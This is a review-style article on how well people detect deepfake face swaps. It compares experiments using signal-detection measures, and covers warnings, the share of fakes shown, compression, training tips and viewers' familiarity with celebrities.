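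Whether people beat software on these clips depends mostly on the software. The students got 63% right, compared with 49% and 39% for two detection programs. But the programs date from 2018 and 2019, and nobody had trained them on this collection. The better one labeled 83% of the deepfakes and 86% of the genuine clips as fake, so it was useless here. The contest winner, which was trained on the contest's videos, was right on 80% of the 50 clips in Groh and colleagues' experiment, while individual recruited viewers were right 66% of the time.

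### Pooling the judgements of many viewers

Groh and colleagues also averaged all the answers for each clip and counted the crowd as right if the average fell on the correct side of 50%. The recruited crowd got 76% of the clips right, ten percentage points more than its typical member. The crowd of visitors got 80%, the same as the contest winner, and the crowd of visitors who had seen at least ten clips got 86%.

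Averaging viewers' judgments works because individual errors, such as being distracted or misreading a shadow, mostly cancel out, but errors that everyone shares don't. The recruited crowd misjudged 12 of the 50 clips, and ten of those were deepfakes. Some swaps therefore looked real to most people, and asking more people would not have helped.

A good crowd score is a poor guide to how well one person would do on a video call. But it shows that the clips contained more visible evidence than any one viewer reliably used, so convincing edits can't fully explain a modest individual score.

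### Faces upside down, split or with the eyes covered

People recognise faces partly as wholes, and less well when a face is upside down or its parts are out of line. Groh and colleagues used this to test what viewers rely on to spot deepfakes. Half the clips, chosen at random, appeared normally. The rest appeared upside down, with the top and bottom halves of the face out of line, or with a thin black bar over the eyes. The table below gives rates for the recruited viewers, except in the last column, which is for the website's visitors.

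| How the clip appeared | H | F | d' | d' (visitors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 25% | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| Eyes covered | 54% | 28% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Upside down | 60% | 36% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Halves out of line | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.78 |

All three changes made viewers less sensitive, and the effects ranked in the same order in both groups. Turning the clip upside down is the most informative change because it hides nothing, so flaws such as a blurred edge or a patch of the wrong skin tone are still there. If viewers only searched for such flaws, they should have done nearly as well with the clip upside down, so some of their ability probably comes from a sense of whether the whole face looks right. Covering the eyes is harder to interpret because the bar may have hidden flaws around them.

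The recruited viewers caught as many deepfakes when the clips were upside down as when they were upright, but the share of genuine videos they called fake rose by about ten percentage points. In the paired experiment, viewers were 5.6 percentage points less accurate on upside-down videos.

Viewers could still tell altered from unaltered video when the face was split in two, with d' (a measure of sensitivity) well above zero. They must therefore also use cues that remain after the split, such as flicker.

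### Face swaps in home videos

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, wanted footage closer to what ordinary people film. The idea came from a US judge who asked them to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. In the resulting video, the camera moved a lot and the face was often small or partly hidden, and both people and detection software struggled with it.

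Researchers paid 100 people to film themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, five videos each. They then swapped the face in all 500 videos with FaceFusion, a free program, using five of its swapping models. The originals and the altered versions make up a set of 1,000 clips called CharadesDF. For comparison, they took 1,000 clips from DF40, a collection of mostly frontal, well-lit faces from YouTube. Half of these were fakes, made with seven face-swap methods and three methods that edit expressions or lips.

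A separate group of 100 people from the United States judged each set. Each person rated 60 random clips of about 30 seconds on a five-point scale from "definitely a deepfake" to "definitely authentic". Viewers were right 74.3% of the time on DF40 and 78.4% on CharadesDF. The main results include the area under the ROC curve, 0.823 for DF40 and 0.846 for CharadesDF, but not hit and false-alarm rates. Those areas correspond to a d' of about 1.3 and 1.4 if the usual assumptions hold.

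The researchers also trained 32 detection programs on three different collections, which produced 95 working versions. These averaged 61.0% on DF40, though some did well, and 53.7% on CharadesDF, where nearly all were close to guessing. When the researchers combined the programs' answers, giving more weight to the more accurate programs, they reached 86.9% on DF40, close to the 89.0% from combining people's answers in the same way. On CharadesDF, this method gave 60.7% for the programs and 92.8% for people.

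The study's design may partly explain the CharadesDF score. Each person who filmed at home appears in ten clips, five with their own face and five with someone else's. If each viewer's 60 clips were drawn at random, they would include about nine pairs showing the same body, and probably the same home, once with the real face and once with another. A viewer who noticed such a pair could detect the swap no matter how realistic it looked.

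Viewers in this study were overconfident too. The researchers counted "definitely" as 100% sure and "likely" as 75%, which put average confidence at about 84% on DF40 and 87% on CharadesDF, nine or ten points above accuracy. That gap is half the size of the one in *Fooled twice*, although the conversion is rough. Viewers were surer when they were right than when they were wrong, but how good they thought they were before the test did not predict their scores.

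### The results side by side

In every experiment below, half of the items were genuine. Where a paper's main results give both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, d' is calculated from them. Figures marked "about" are estimates, based on the share correct for Rössler and colleagues (assuming viewers did not favor either answer) and on the area under the curve for Postiglione and colleagues.

| Study | What viewers judged | Edits | Viewers | Correct | H | F | d' |
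|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler and colleagues | Frames, uncompressed | Swaps and expression edits | 204 | 68.7% | not given | not given | about 0.97 |
| Rössler and colleagues | Frames, heavily compressed | Swaps and expression edits | the same 204 | 58.7% | not given | not given | about 0.44 |
| Köbis and colleagues | 10-second clips | Mostly swaps | 210 | 57.6% | 40% | 25% | 0.43 |
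| Groh and colleagues | 10-second clips | Mostly swaps | 304 recruited | 66% | 60% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Groh and colleagues | 10-second clips | Mostly swaps | 9,188 visitors | 69% | 68% | 22% | 1.22 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 10-second clips | Mostly swaps | 1,901 | 63% | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Still pictures | Wholly generated faces | 2,203 | 49% | 31% | 33% | −0.06 |
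| Postiglione and colleagues | 30-second clips, DF40 | Seven swap methods, three others | 100 | 74.3% | not given | not given | about 1.3 |
| Postiglione and colleagues | 30-second clips, CharadesDF | Swaps only | 100 | 78.4% | not given | not given | about 1.4 |

For moving clips, the false-alarm rate is between 22% and 25% in all four rows that give it, and the students in the DF26 study had nearly the same rate. Viewers seem to call about a quarter of genuine clips fake, regardless of who they are or which fakes they also see. The hit rate ranges from 40% to 68%, so most of the disagreement between these studies comes from the altered clips.

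Viewers tend to judge clips as real just as consistently, even when they know that half are fake. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people rely on their experience of everyday video, where fakes are rare, and don't fully adjust for the higher proportion in the study.

### Why the scores differ

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a study of warning labels, attributes the mixed findings partly to differences in experimental design and in the quality, content and context of the videos. In the studies above, the choice of clips probably matters most. Köbis and colleagues, Groh and colleagues and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues all used ten-second clips from the same contest, yet their d' ranges from 0.43 to 1.22. Köbis and colleagues chose from videos that were hard for software to classify, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues removed clips with poor lighting or sound, and Groh and colleagues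 sampled at random. Within a single older experiment by Korshunov and Marcel, hit rates also varied with the deepfakes used, from 24.5% to 71.1%, according to *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022).

Knowing which program made a face swap isn't enough to predict how easily people will spot it. In the DF26 study, viewers had a d' of about 0.5 on swaps made by InSwapper and HifiFace. In CharadesDF, d' was about 1.4 overall, though models with those names made three fifths of the altered clips. The two studies differed in footage, settings and clip length.

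Results averaged over several kinds of edit are even harder to apply to face swaps. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) report in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* that people were poor at detecting the best deepfakes, but most of the tools in the study animate a talking head or transfer expressions. The pool contained seven altered clips for every genuine one, which makes percent correct a poor guide to detection ability, though the researchers also measured d' and c.

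**Picture quality.** Compression hid the edits in Rössler and colleagues' frames. Groh and colleagues' recruited crowd also did worse on grainy, blurry or very dark clips, judging 8 of 14 correctly, compared with 29 of the other 36. Individual viewers were 8.8 points less accurate on clips that showed someone with dark skin, though only 12 clips did.

Poor footage doesn't always make a swap harder to spot. Viewers did slightly better on the phone videos in CharadesDF than on the cleaner clips in DF40. Of the 20 features that Postiglione and colleagues measured, the size of the face in the frame best predicted people's accuracy. On DF40, accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest. Blur had no significant effect once they corrected for testing so many features. Viewers may miss a swap on a small, distant face because they can see little of it, so a miss doesn't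 show that the swap would be convincing in close-up.

The 30-second clips produced the highest scores. A longer clip gives a flaw more time to appear, but the studies differ in too many other ways to credit length alone. Groh and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every extra ten seconds a viewer took to answer, but people probably take longer on clips they find hard.

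The soundtrack of a face swap should do little to help viewers detect it unless the original voice doesn't suit the new face. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues played the clips with sound to about half of their viewers and muted them for the rest, but their main scores combine the two groups.

Detection seems to vary much less between groups of people than between clips. Among the students Pehlivanoglu and colleagues studied, those who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking, were in a less cheerful mood or used technology more were slightly better at spotting deepfakes. These traits, together with age, gender and whether the clip had sound, explained about 10% of the variation. Postiglione and colleagues found no reliable effect of age, gender, technical skill or familiarity with deepfakes.

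### Moving and still faces

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also tested still pictures. Another 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, a program that creates faces of people who don't exist. The students called 31% of the generated faces and 33% of the photographs fake, and the area under the curve was 0.53, so they were essentially guessing. Since other students did clearly better on the video clips, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that motion helps people detect deepfakes.

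Motion may well help, but this comparison can't show that, because the type of fake changed along with the motion. A generated portrait has no original performer, blending edge or mismatch between face and body, whereas most of the altered clips were face swaps, which can have all three. The researchers had also removed pictures with visible flaws. The two groups used different rating scales, as the paper acknowledges.

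People can sometimes detect altered faces in still images too. In Rössler and colleagues' study, viewers reached a d' of about 0.97 on uncompressed frames from edited videos, as high as some of the results for moving clips.

The better evidence that motion helps detection comes from comparing two studies. Rössler and colleagues' viewers found still frames from NeuralTextures the hardest to spot. In *VideoForensicsHQ*, viewers called 85.7% of moving NeuralTextures clips fake and 15% of genuine videos fake, a d' of about 2.1. The studies used different viewers and selected clips differently, which limits the comparison. The clips were also expression edits, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to face swaps.

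Motion may help viewers spot face swaps because a single frame can't show flicker. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, recruited viewers were 24 percentage points more accurate on clips with a flickering face. Newer tools that generate runs of frames together should remove some of that advantage. None of these studies showed the same face swaps to similar viewers as video and as single frames, which researchers would need to do to measure how much motion helps.

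## What viewers are told, taught and shown

In nearly all of the experiments described so far, viewers were informed observers, meaning they knew beforehand that some clips were altered. Most people who come across a face swap on a phone or in a video call are not looking for one, so we need to know how much of an informed observer's score comes from having been told.

A warning can direct attention to the places where edits go wrong, such as the edge of the face, which raises sensitivity (d'). It can also make the viewer readier to call anything fake, which lowers the cutoff and raises false alarms along with hits. The second effect alone can look like a big improvement. The trusting viewer from the earlier example calls 31% of altered clips and 7% of unaltered ones fake. If a warning removes that viewer's bias (c) and does nothing else, those figures become 69% and 31%. The hit rate more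 than doubles, but the viewer can't tell the clips apart any better than before.

Many researchers also tell viewers what share of the clips is altered, usually half, which gives viewers an idea of how many to call fake.

### Viewers who are not looking for fakes

The best way to separate these effects would be to show everyone the same clips, ask the same question and warn only some viewers. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) comes fairly close to this design. Its fakes are lip-sync edits of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with computer-generated voices, so viewers' scores don't transfer to face swaps, but the effect of asking about fakes is still informative.

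In one experiment, 302 people judged whether each video was fabricated or authentic. In another, 200 people were given speeches from the same set, some as video and others as audio or text, and wrote down what came to mind. Three researchers marked the answers that voiced suspicion that a speech was fake. The rates for the videos with sound are below, with d' and c calculated from them.

| What viewers did | Fakes called fake | Genuine videos called fake | d' | c |
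|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged each video real or fake | 72% | 14% | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| Wrote whatever came to mind | 32% | 6% | 1.10 | 1.01 |

Both sensitivity and the cutoff changed. If only the cutoff had moved, d' would have stayed at 1.66, and the hit rate at 6% false alarms would have been 54%. So viewers' reluctance to raise the subject explains a little under half of the 40-point drop in hits, and lower sensitivity explains the rest. This split is rough because people can have a doubt without writing it down, and because one of the three researchers marked twice as many answers suspicious as either of the others did.

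The same experiment included an obvious fake, in which a man's face and glasses change shape, shown to some people first and to others last. Those who saw it first voiced suspicion of the fabricated speeches 7.4 percentage points more often, a difference just short of statistical significance, and of the genuine speeches 6.3 points more often. Because genuine speeches rarely drew suspicion to begin with, seeing the obvious fake first did not make viewers better at telling the two apart. Similarly, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that a general warning about deepfakes made people disbelieve the accompanying videos whether they were real or fake.

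In that study, Lewis and colleagues tested viewers on a well-known deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise, made by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume, mixed with genuine clips of Cruise from YouTube. All 1,080 participants, who were in the UK, first watched a one-minute excerpt from a real interview so that they had some idea of how he looks and talks. A control group of 361 then watched five genuine clips. A second group of 354 watched four of those clips plus the deepfake, which came fourth. The researchers gave neither group a warning, and afterwards asked both whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary.

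In the control group, 34.1% of people reported something odd about unaltered footage. In the group that saw the deepfake, 32.9% reported something odd, so adding the deepfake made no measurable difference.

One question about five clips is a blunt instrument, but a rough calculation suggests that it should have picked up an ability like that of informed observers. Suppose each genuine clip strikes 8% of viewers as odd, independently of the others. Over five clips, this produces the control group's 34%. With a d' of 0.7, 24% would find the deepfake odd, and the share noticing something would rise to about 46%. The difference Lewis and colleagues measured had a standard error of 3.5 points, so a rise of 12 points would have been hard to miss. (The independence assumption is generous. Someone who finds one clip odd probably finds others odd too, which would make the expected rise smaller.)

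A few people may have noticed the swap. Those who reported something odd most often named the second clip, which was genuine, but the deepfake was the next most often named.

Younger people were more likely to report something odd, by 5.3 points for every ten years of age, and so were people who already knew about deepfakes, by 11.6 points. Neither group was significantly better at reporting something odd when there was a deepfake.

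Groh and colleagues also cite a study of unprepared viewers by Lovato and colleagues, who showed people clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge and asked how likeable they were before asking whether the person in the video was real. Viewers were right 51% of the time. Informed observers mostly score 58% to 69% on clips from that collection, though the question was also worded differently.

### Finding one altered clip among five

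Lewis and colleagues told a third group, of 365 people, that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake, and asked them to pick any they thought were fake. To be counted as correct, participants had to pick only the deepfake, and 21.6% did.

With five clips, it's tempting to compare that figure with 20% and conclude that people were guessing. But 20% is the right comparison only if everyone names exactly one clip. Here people could name several, and a guesser who names two or more can never be correct, because at least one of those clips must be genuine. In this group 45% named more than one clip and 55% named one, so for people who guess but answer in the same pattern, the expected score is

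0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11

or 11%. For guessers who are equally likely to name any combination of clips, it is lower still. There are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations with at least one clip in them, and only one is correct, which gives about 3%. The observed 21.6% is therefore roughly double what guessing would produce, at the least.

The results from people who named a single clip show this more directly. About 79 of 201 were right (39.3%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 46%), compared with 20% expected from guessing. A viewer who picks the most suspicious of five clips needs a d' of about 0.7 to do this well, which is in the range other researchers found for ten-second clips of strangers. However, people willing to name one clip may not be typical.

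The scoring rule is also very strict. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges 65% of individual clips correctly would get all five right only 11.6% of the time (0.65⁵). They correctly conclude that most people could not single out the deepfake, but a modest ability to tell altered from unaltered clips would give the same result.

The share of warned viewers who identified the deepfake could be anywhere from 21.6% to 66.6%, because the results group together everyone who named several clips, whether or not the deepfake was among them. Of the warned viewers, 78.4% said at least one genuine clip was fake. Comparing them with the unwarned groups doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because those groups were asked a different question.

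### How common the altered clips are

Telling viewers that half the clips are altered doesn't reliably make them answer "fake" half the time. Köbis and colleagues told their viewers this, and they still answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time. Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, told 454 people the same thing, also using ten-second clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, and those viewers called 51% of the clips real.

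Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.7% in Somoray and Miller's study and 57.6% in the earlier study by Köbis and colleagues. Together with the share of "real" answers in each study, these figures imply that Somoray and Miller's viewers caught about 60% of the deepfakes, compared with 40% in the earlier study, and wrongly flagged 38% of the genuine clips, compared with 25%. Sensitivity, which measures how well viewers told the two kinds of video apart, was 0.54 in Somoray and Miller's study and 0.43 in the earlier one. Most of the 20-point gap in hit rates therefore reflects a greater tendency among Somoray and Miller's viewers to answer "fake". Somoray and Miller suspect that motivation explains the difference, because their viewers were unpaid volunteers from Reddit and Facebook who expected to see their score at the end, while Köbis and colleagues' viewers were paid.

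Outside experiments, altered clips are a small minority of what people watch. To test how this affects detection, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva ran the same task under five conditions, with about 180 people in each (*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, 2024). Viewers watched muted 12-second clips, cropped to the face, and learned after every answer whether they were right. Half the clips were deepfakes in the baseline condition, and 20% were in the second.

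When deepfakes were rarer, the hit rate fell from 73% to 55% and the false-alarm rate from 28% to 16%. Sensitivity hardly changed (1.29 and 1.19, not a significant difference), but bias went from −0.01 to 0.48. Viewers could see the flaws about as well as before but needed to see more of them before saying "fake".

This is a sensible response, but viewers moved their cutoff less than half the distance that would have given the most correct answers. The best cutoff lies ln(0.8/0.2)/d' above the midpoint between the two averages, or about 1.16 for a d' of 1.19.

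Groh and colleagues seem to contradict this. In another of their experiments on political speeches, 1,006 people each judged 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the researchers conclude that the share of fakes has no significant effect on people's ability to discern them. But the overall figure combines two changes that nearly cancel. People who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 points more accurate on genuine speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones than people who saw 4, because they called both kinds fake less often.

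In both experiments, the share of altered clips moved the cutoff and left sensitivity about the same. The cutoff moved in a different direction in each, most likely because of a difference in feedback. Josephs and colleagues' viewers found out after each clip whether it was fake, so they could learn that fakes were rare and adjust. Groh and colleagues did not reveal the share or the answers until the end. Without that information, people may assume the mix is fairly even, as the students in the DF26 study seem to have done. If a person expects 10 fakes and gets 16, they have to raise the cutoff to keep the number they call fake near 10. If they get 4, they have to lower it.

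Groh and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that people expect few fakes and so are reluctant to call something fake. The two experiments also used different material. One used muted clips of strangers, and the other used presidents, in formats from transcripts to full video.

Rarity also changes what a "fake" answer is worth. If p is the share of altered clips, the chance that a clip called fake really is altered is

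p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

Lewis and colleagues use a version of this formula to argue that warnings can backfire. With the rates from Josephs and colleagues, viewers who call a clip fake are right 72% of the time when half the clips are altered and 46% of the time when a fifth are. If one clip in a hundred were altered and viewers kept the rates they had when a fifth were, about 3% of the clips they called fake would actually be altered.

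### Short, blurred and half-watched clips

The other three conditions in Josephs and colleagues' study kept the deepfakes at 50% and made the clips harder to watch.

| Condition | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| Only 20% of clips altered | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Clip stops after two seconds | 65% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Viewer counts digits at the same time | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
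| Heavy compression | 66% | 40% | about 0.67 | −0.08 |

(For heavy compression, the paper's appendix prints a d' of 4.57, which must be a slip, because the two rates give 0.67.)

In the digit-counting condition, nine digits flashed on the video one after another, and viewers had to report how many were odd as well as whether the clip was fake. This reduced their sensitivity by about a fifth, as did cutting the clip to two seconds.

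Compression reduced performance far more, roughly halving d', as it did with Rössler and colleagues' still frames. Most of the change was in the false-alarm rate, which rose from 28% to 40%. Blurring and blocky edges hide some of the flaws in a swap, but they also make genuine faces look edited. A study that uses poor footage for both its altered and unaltered clips may get a low score as much because genuine faces look edited as because flaws in the swaps are hidden.

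Losing ten of the twelve seconds may have mattered so little because many viewers didn't use them. In the baseline condition, where viewers could watch the whole clip, half answered within about 2.8 seconds. People seem to form an impression of a face quickly and stop there. Extra time doesn't seem to help those who take it, either. Somoray and Miller let people replay ten-second clips as often as they liked, and the average viewer spent 35 seconds on each page, but time spent had no relation to accuracy (r = −0.03). People probably spend longer on hard clips, though, so only an experiment that randomly assigned the number of viewings could show whether a second look helps.

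Combining viewers' judgments reduced most of these effects. The majority verdict was right for 84% of clips in the baseline condition, 80% to 82% when the fakes were rare, the clips were short or the viewers were distracted, and 72% under heavy compression. The evidence that distracted viewers missed was apparently still in the clips, since different people missed different parts of it, whereas compression destroyed some of it for everyone.

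Josephs and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments underestimate how easily deepfakes fool people. The direction of the effects supports this, but their baseline score of 1.29 is somewhat high. In an earlier version of the paper, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023), they attribute this to clips that showed little but the face and all came from one source, and to feedback that taught viewers what to look for. They had also removed the worst deepfakes and any they could not tell from the real face. Every remaining altered clip therefore had something to see, so the score can't be used to estimate how often a swap leaves no visible sign.

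### A display that magnifies flaws

Josephs and colleagues also tried to make the flaws easier to see. Their software predicts which parts of a face contain flaws that people would notice and exaggerates the motion there, so the face ripples and warps. They call the result a Deepfake Caricature. Another 900 people did the same five tasks with these versions in place of the ordinary deepfakes. Hit rates rose to 93–95% in every condition, and the false-alarm rate in the baseline condition dropped to 3%.

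These figures measure how well people recognize a warning signal added to the fakes. The software distorted only the altered clips, so viewers just had to learn from the feedback that a rippling face means a fake. In practice, a program would first have to decide which clips to distort, and it would make mistakes.

In a second study, 298 people first rated an ordinary clip, then saw either a written verdict from the "model" or the distorted version, and could change their rating. The verdicts were always correct. The distorted videos persuaded people more often than the text did, especially for deepfakes that were hard to spot, but people who saw them still reached only 64.4% accuracy. With no feedback and an answer already given, many stuck to their first impression even when the face visibly wobbled.

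### Tips and training

Somoray and Miller gave half of their viewers ten tips from the MIT Media Lab for spotting altered video, such as checking whether the skin looks too smooth or too wrinkled, or whether facial hair looks natural. Those viewers were right 61% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. The tips did not make people more confident either.

People had been swapping advice in the comments under the Reddit post that advertised the study, so the control group might have read similar tips, which could explain why the tips hadn't helped. In *Spotting fakes*, Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the experiment with 391 people, mostly recruited through their university and personal contacts. Again the tips didn't help. The group that had them scored 60%, and the group that didn't scored 61%.

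This time the researchers also asked people how they had done the task. Of those who had read the tips, 16% mentioned skin in general, compared with 1% of the control group, and 20% mentioned the look of the eyes, compared with 8%. The control group more often mentioned body movement (25% against 6%) and gut feeling (10% against 1%). Holmes and colleagues take this as evidence that the tips changed what people paid attention to and that the tips themselves are at fault. That may be right, but the researchers asked the control group what strategies it had used, and asked the other group which of the tips had helped most and what else it had tried. The second question encourages people to repeat the tips even if they looked at something else.

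A second, smaller study in the same paper recorded attention more directly by having 32 people wear eye-tracking glasses while they judged ten clips. None of them received tips, so the study can't show whether tips change where people look. They looked mostly at the eyes and mouth, and where they looked differed little between deepfakes and genuine clips, or between right and wrong answers. The share of time they spent on the eyes or the mouth was unrelated to accuracy. Those who looked at the body more did somewhat worse, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. With only 32 people, the study could have missed any relationship that wasn't fairly strong.

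Holmes and colleagues suggest teaching people to look at the boundary of the face and at mismatches between face and body. This makes sense given how a face swap works, but none of these studies tested it. Some evidence suggests that certain cues are more useful than others. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people who said they relied on the look of the face got 84% of the deepfakes right, while those who said they relied on production quality got 48%. However, people chose their own cues and may have named whatever stood out in an easy clip.

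Guided practice seems to work better than a written list. Holmes and colleagues report that Tahir and colleagues improved people's accuracy on videos by walking them through examples one by one. Groh and colleagues report that in what appears to be the same experiment, with 94 participants, training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with the control group.

That is a large gain, but the test contained 25 deepfakes and only 4 genuine videos. With this mix, even viewers who can't tell the clips apart gain 0.72 points of accuracy for every extra point in their share of "fake" answers. If the training only made viewers more suspicious, so that they answered "fake" 33 points more often, their accuracy would also rise by 24 points. The accuracy figure alone can't show whether viewers learned to see the flaws.

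Feedback has also had mixed results. In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, where people learned after each speech whether it was fabricated, accuracy rose by 0.12 points per speech, or about 4 points over the 32-speech session. In the two later experiments where people judged fabricated speeches without feedback, accuracy did not change significantly. For still images, Holmes and colleagues cite studies in which feedback improved detection and another in which the gain disappeared once the researchers used better fakes.

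The most encouraging recent result also concerns still images. Researchers at the Emotions and Faces Lab successfully trained people to recognise AI-generated faces, according to the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026). Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, writes that training people to attend to the right visual cues nearly doubled their accuracy at spotting such faces. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at about 50% or below. If the score is the share of AI-generated faces that people identified as such, part of the gain could come from people becoming more inclined to call any face AI-generated.

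Even if the whole gain is real, it may not carry over to face swaps, because wholly generated portraits have different flaws from faces blended into real footage.

### Whether informed observers set an upper limit

Researchers often treat the scores of informed observers as a best case, reasoning that people who miss face swaps when looking for them will miss more when they aren't. Somoray and Miller say their figures "might be considered best-case estimates" for this reason.

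The evidence on attention mostly supports this. People who weren't asked about fakes were less sensitive to the fabricated speeches, Lewis and colleagues' unwarned viewers showed almost no sign of noticing the Cruise deepfake, and counting digits lowered sensitivity among people who were trying to spot fakes. Someone scrolling through muted clips of strangers will probably do worse than the participants in these experiments.

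But Somoray and Miller raise the opposite possibility, that people outside the laboratory have information the experiment withholds, such as where a video came from and whether its message is plausible. Most detection experiments deliberately remove this information to isolate what people can see in the picture. Their results are a best case for spotting visual flaws in isolated clips, but people in ordinary life have other ways to find out that a video is fake.

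In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, people correctly judged 64% of the silent videos of speeches and 86% of the same videos with sound. Some of that gain came from voice actors who didn't sound quite right. Face swaps usually keep the performer's voice, so a viewer who knows the voice of the person whose face was inserted can recognize the swap at once.

Background knowledge may help mainly with genuine clips. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people judged videos of public figures with sound. Those who combined several kinds of cue, such as what they heard and what they knew, tended to be better at recognising real videos but no better at catching deepfakes. The groups were small and other explanations are possible, but the pattern fits how people use context, since a familiar speech or a trusted source gives them a reason to accept a clip that looks a little strange.

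Participants in an experiment can only replay a clip they doubt, but viewers elsewhere can also check it. Someone watching a video online can look for the original footage, and someone on a video call can ask a question that only the real person could answer, or hang up and ring back on a known number. A person with a d' of 0.5 who checks on a slight suspicion may be harder to fool than a more sensitive viewer who doesn't. But viewers have to be suspicious before they check, and Lewis and colleagues' unwarned viewers were no more suspicious of a deepfake than of the genuine clips around it.

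## Familiar faces and the celebrity problem

Viewers can judge a clip of a famous person by more than the picture. Someone who recognises Barack Obama already knows how he moves, how he is built and roughly where he has appeared. This knowledge can help a viewer spot a face swap that has no visible flaw, but it can also lead them to accept one that has several. Becker and colleagues note that many detection studies use deepfakes of well-known people, which makes it hard to tell from the studies' scores how convincing deepfakes are in general.

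### Why researchers use celebrities

Face-swapping software learns a face from pictures of it, and famous people have the most pictures online. Nas and de Kleijn (2024), in *Conspiracy thinking and social media use*, point out that this makes famous people the most likely targets of real deepfakes, which is a practical reason to study famous faces.

Researchers can also use existing collections of celebrity clips. The best known is Celeb-DF, the predecessor of the Celeb-DF++ collection used in the DF26 study. It contains 590 genuine clips of 59 celebrities, taken from YouTube interviews, and 5,639 face swaps made from them. The clips average about 13 seconds and have no sound. Celeb-DF was built to train and test detection software, but it also suits psychologists because it includes the genuine clip used to make each swap.

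Celeb-DF contains face swaps among 59 celebrities, so the original performer and the inserted identity are both celebrities. A viewer might know one, both or neither, and this varies from clip to clip.

### How knowing the person changes the answer

A viewer who knows the person shown may notice that the likeness is slightly off, or that the person smiles or tilts their head in a way they never do. The build may also be wrong, because a face swap keeps the performer's body. Noticing these mismatches is the only effect of familiarity that depends on what the edit looks like. It also depends partly on the choice of performer, since better face-swapping software wouldn't correct the build.

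Viewers can also reject a clip because of facts they know, such as that an actress wasn't in that film or that a politician never gave that interview. They can do this without noticing anything odd about the face.

Some viewers will have seen the original interview and will know whose face belongs in it. Well-known fakes pose a similar problem. Nas and de Kleijn warn that people often already know that a deepfake shared on social media is fake, which would affect their answers.

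Familiarity can also make people too ready to accept a face. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. We see the people we know at different ages, in different lighting and with different haircuts, and we learn to treat all these pictures as the same person. We may therefore accept a slightly wrong face as another variation. The researchers cite earlier work in which people who knew a face better judged every picture of it to be a better likeness.

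A film scene shows how much the facts alone can do. Suppose an editor puts Will Smith's face on Keanu Reeves in *The Matrix*, and does it so well that no frame contains a flaw. Everyone who knows that Reeves plays the hero, Neo, will call the clip altered anyway. People who don't know the film have nothing to go on, so they call it altered as often as they would a genuine clip, say 25% of the time. If k is the share of viewers who know the cast, the hit rate is

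H = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

If 80% of viewers know the cast, the hit rate is 85%. With a false-alarm rate of 25% on the genuine clips, that gives a sensitivity (d') of 1.71, higher than the overall score in any of the experiments on ten-second clips of strangers. If 20% know the cast, the hit rate is 40% and d' is 0.42. Köbis and colleagues measured almost exactly these figures, but their clips showed strangers, so viewers must have been responding to something visible in the clips. Here the edit is equally perfect in both cases, and the scores differ only because more people in one audience know the cast.

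The problem gets worse if the genuine clips are also famous scenes. Viewers who know the cast will then never call a genuine clip altered. If they make up 80% of the audience, the false-alarm rate drops to 5% and d' rises to 2.68.

Real audiences know less about films than this example assumes. Murphy, Ching and colleagues, in *Face/Off* (2023), showed 436 people clips and descriptions of film remakes, some of them invented. One was a remake of *The Matrix* with Will Smith, illustrated with a face swap from the internet. The participants thought the study was about their opinions of recent remakes, and 42% of those who gave a definite answer said they had seen the Smith version or at least heard of it. The average across the four invented films was 49%, and it was no higher for people who saw a face swap than for those who only read a description. Calling the film a remake also made it less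 useful to know that Reeves starred in the original, because someone could know that and still believe that Smith starred in a later version.

The researchers then told people that some of the films might be made up and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each was to be real.

| | Real remakes | Invented remakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 61.7 | 30.1 | 31.6 |
| Description and clip | 70.8 | 29.0 | 41.8 |

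People who saw no footage could distinguish real film remakes from invented ones about three quarters as well as people who saw the clips. Seeing a clip made people more confident that the real remakes existed but hardly changed their view of the invented ones. If this had been a detection experiment, most of the apparent skill at spotting face swaps would have come from knowing about films.

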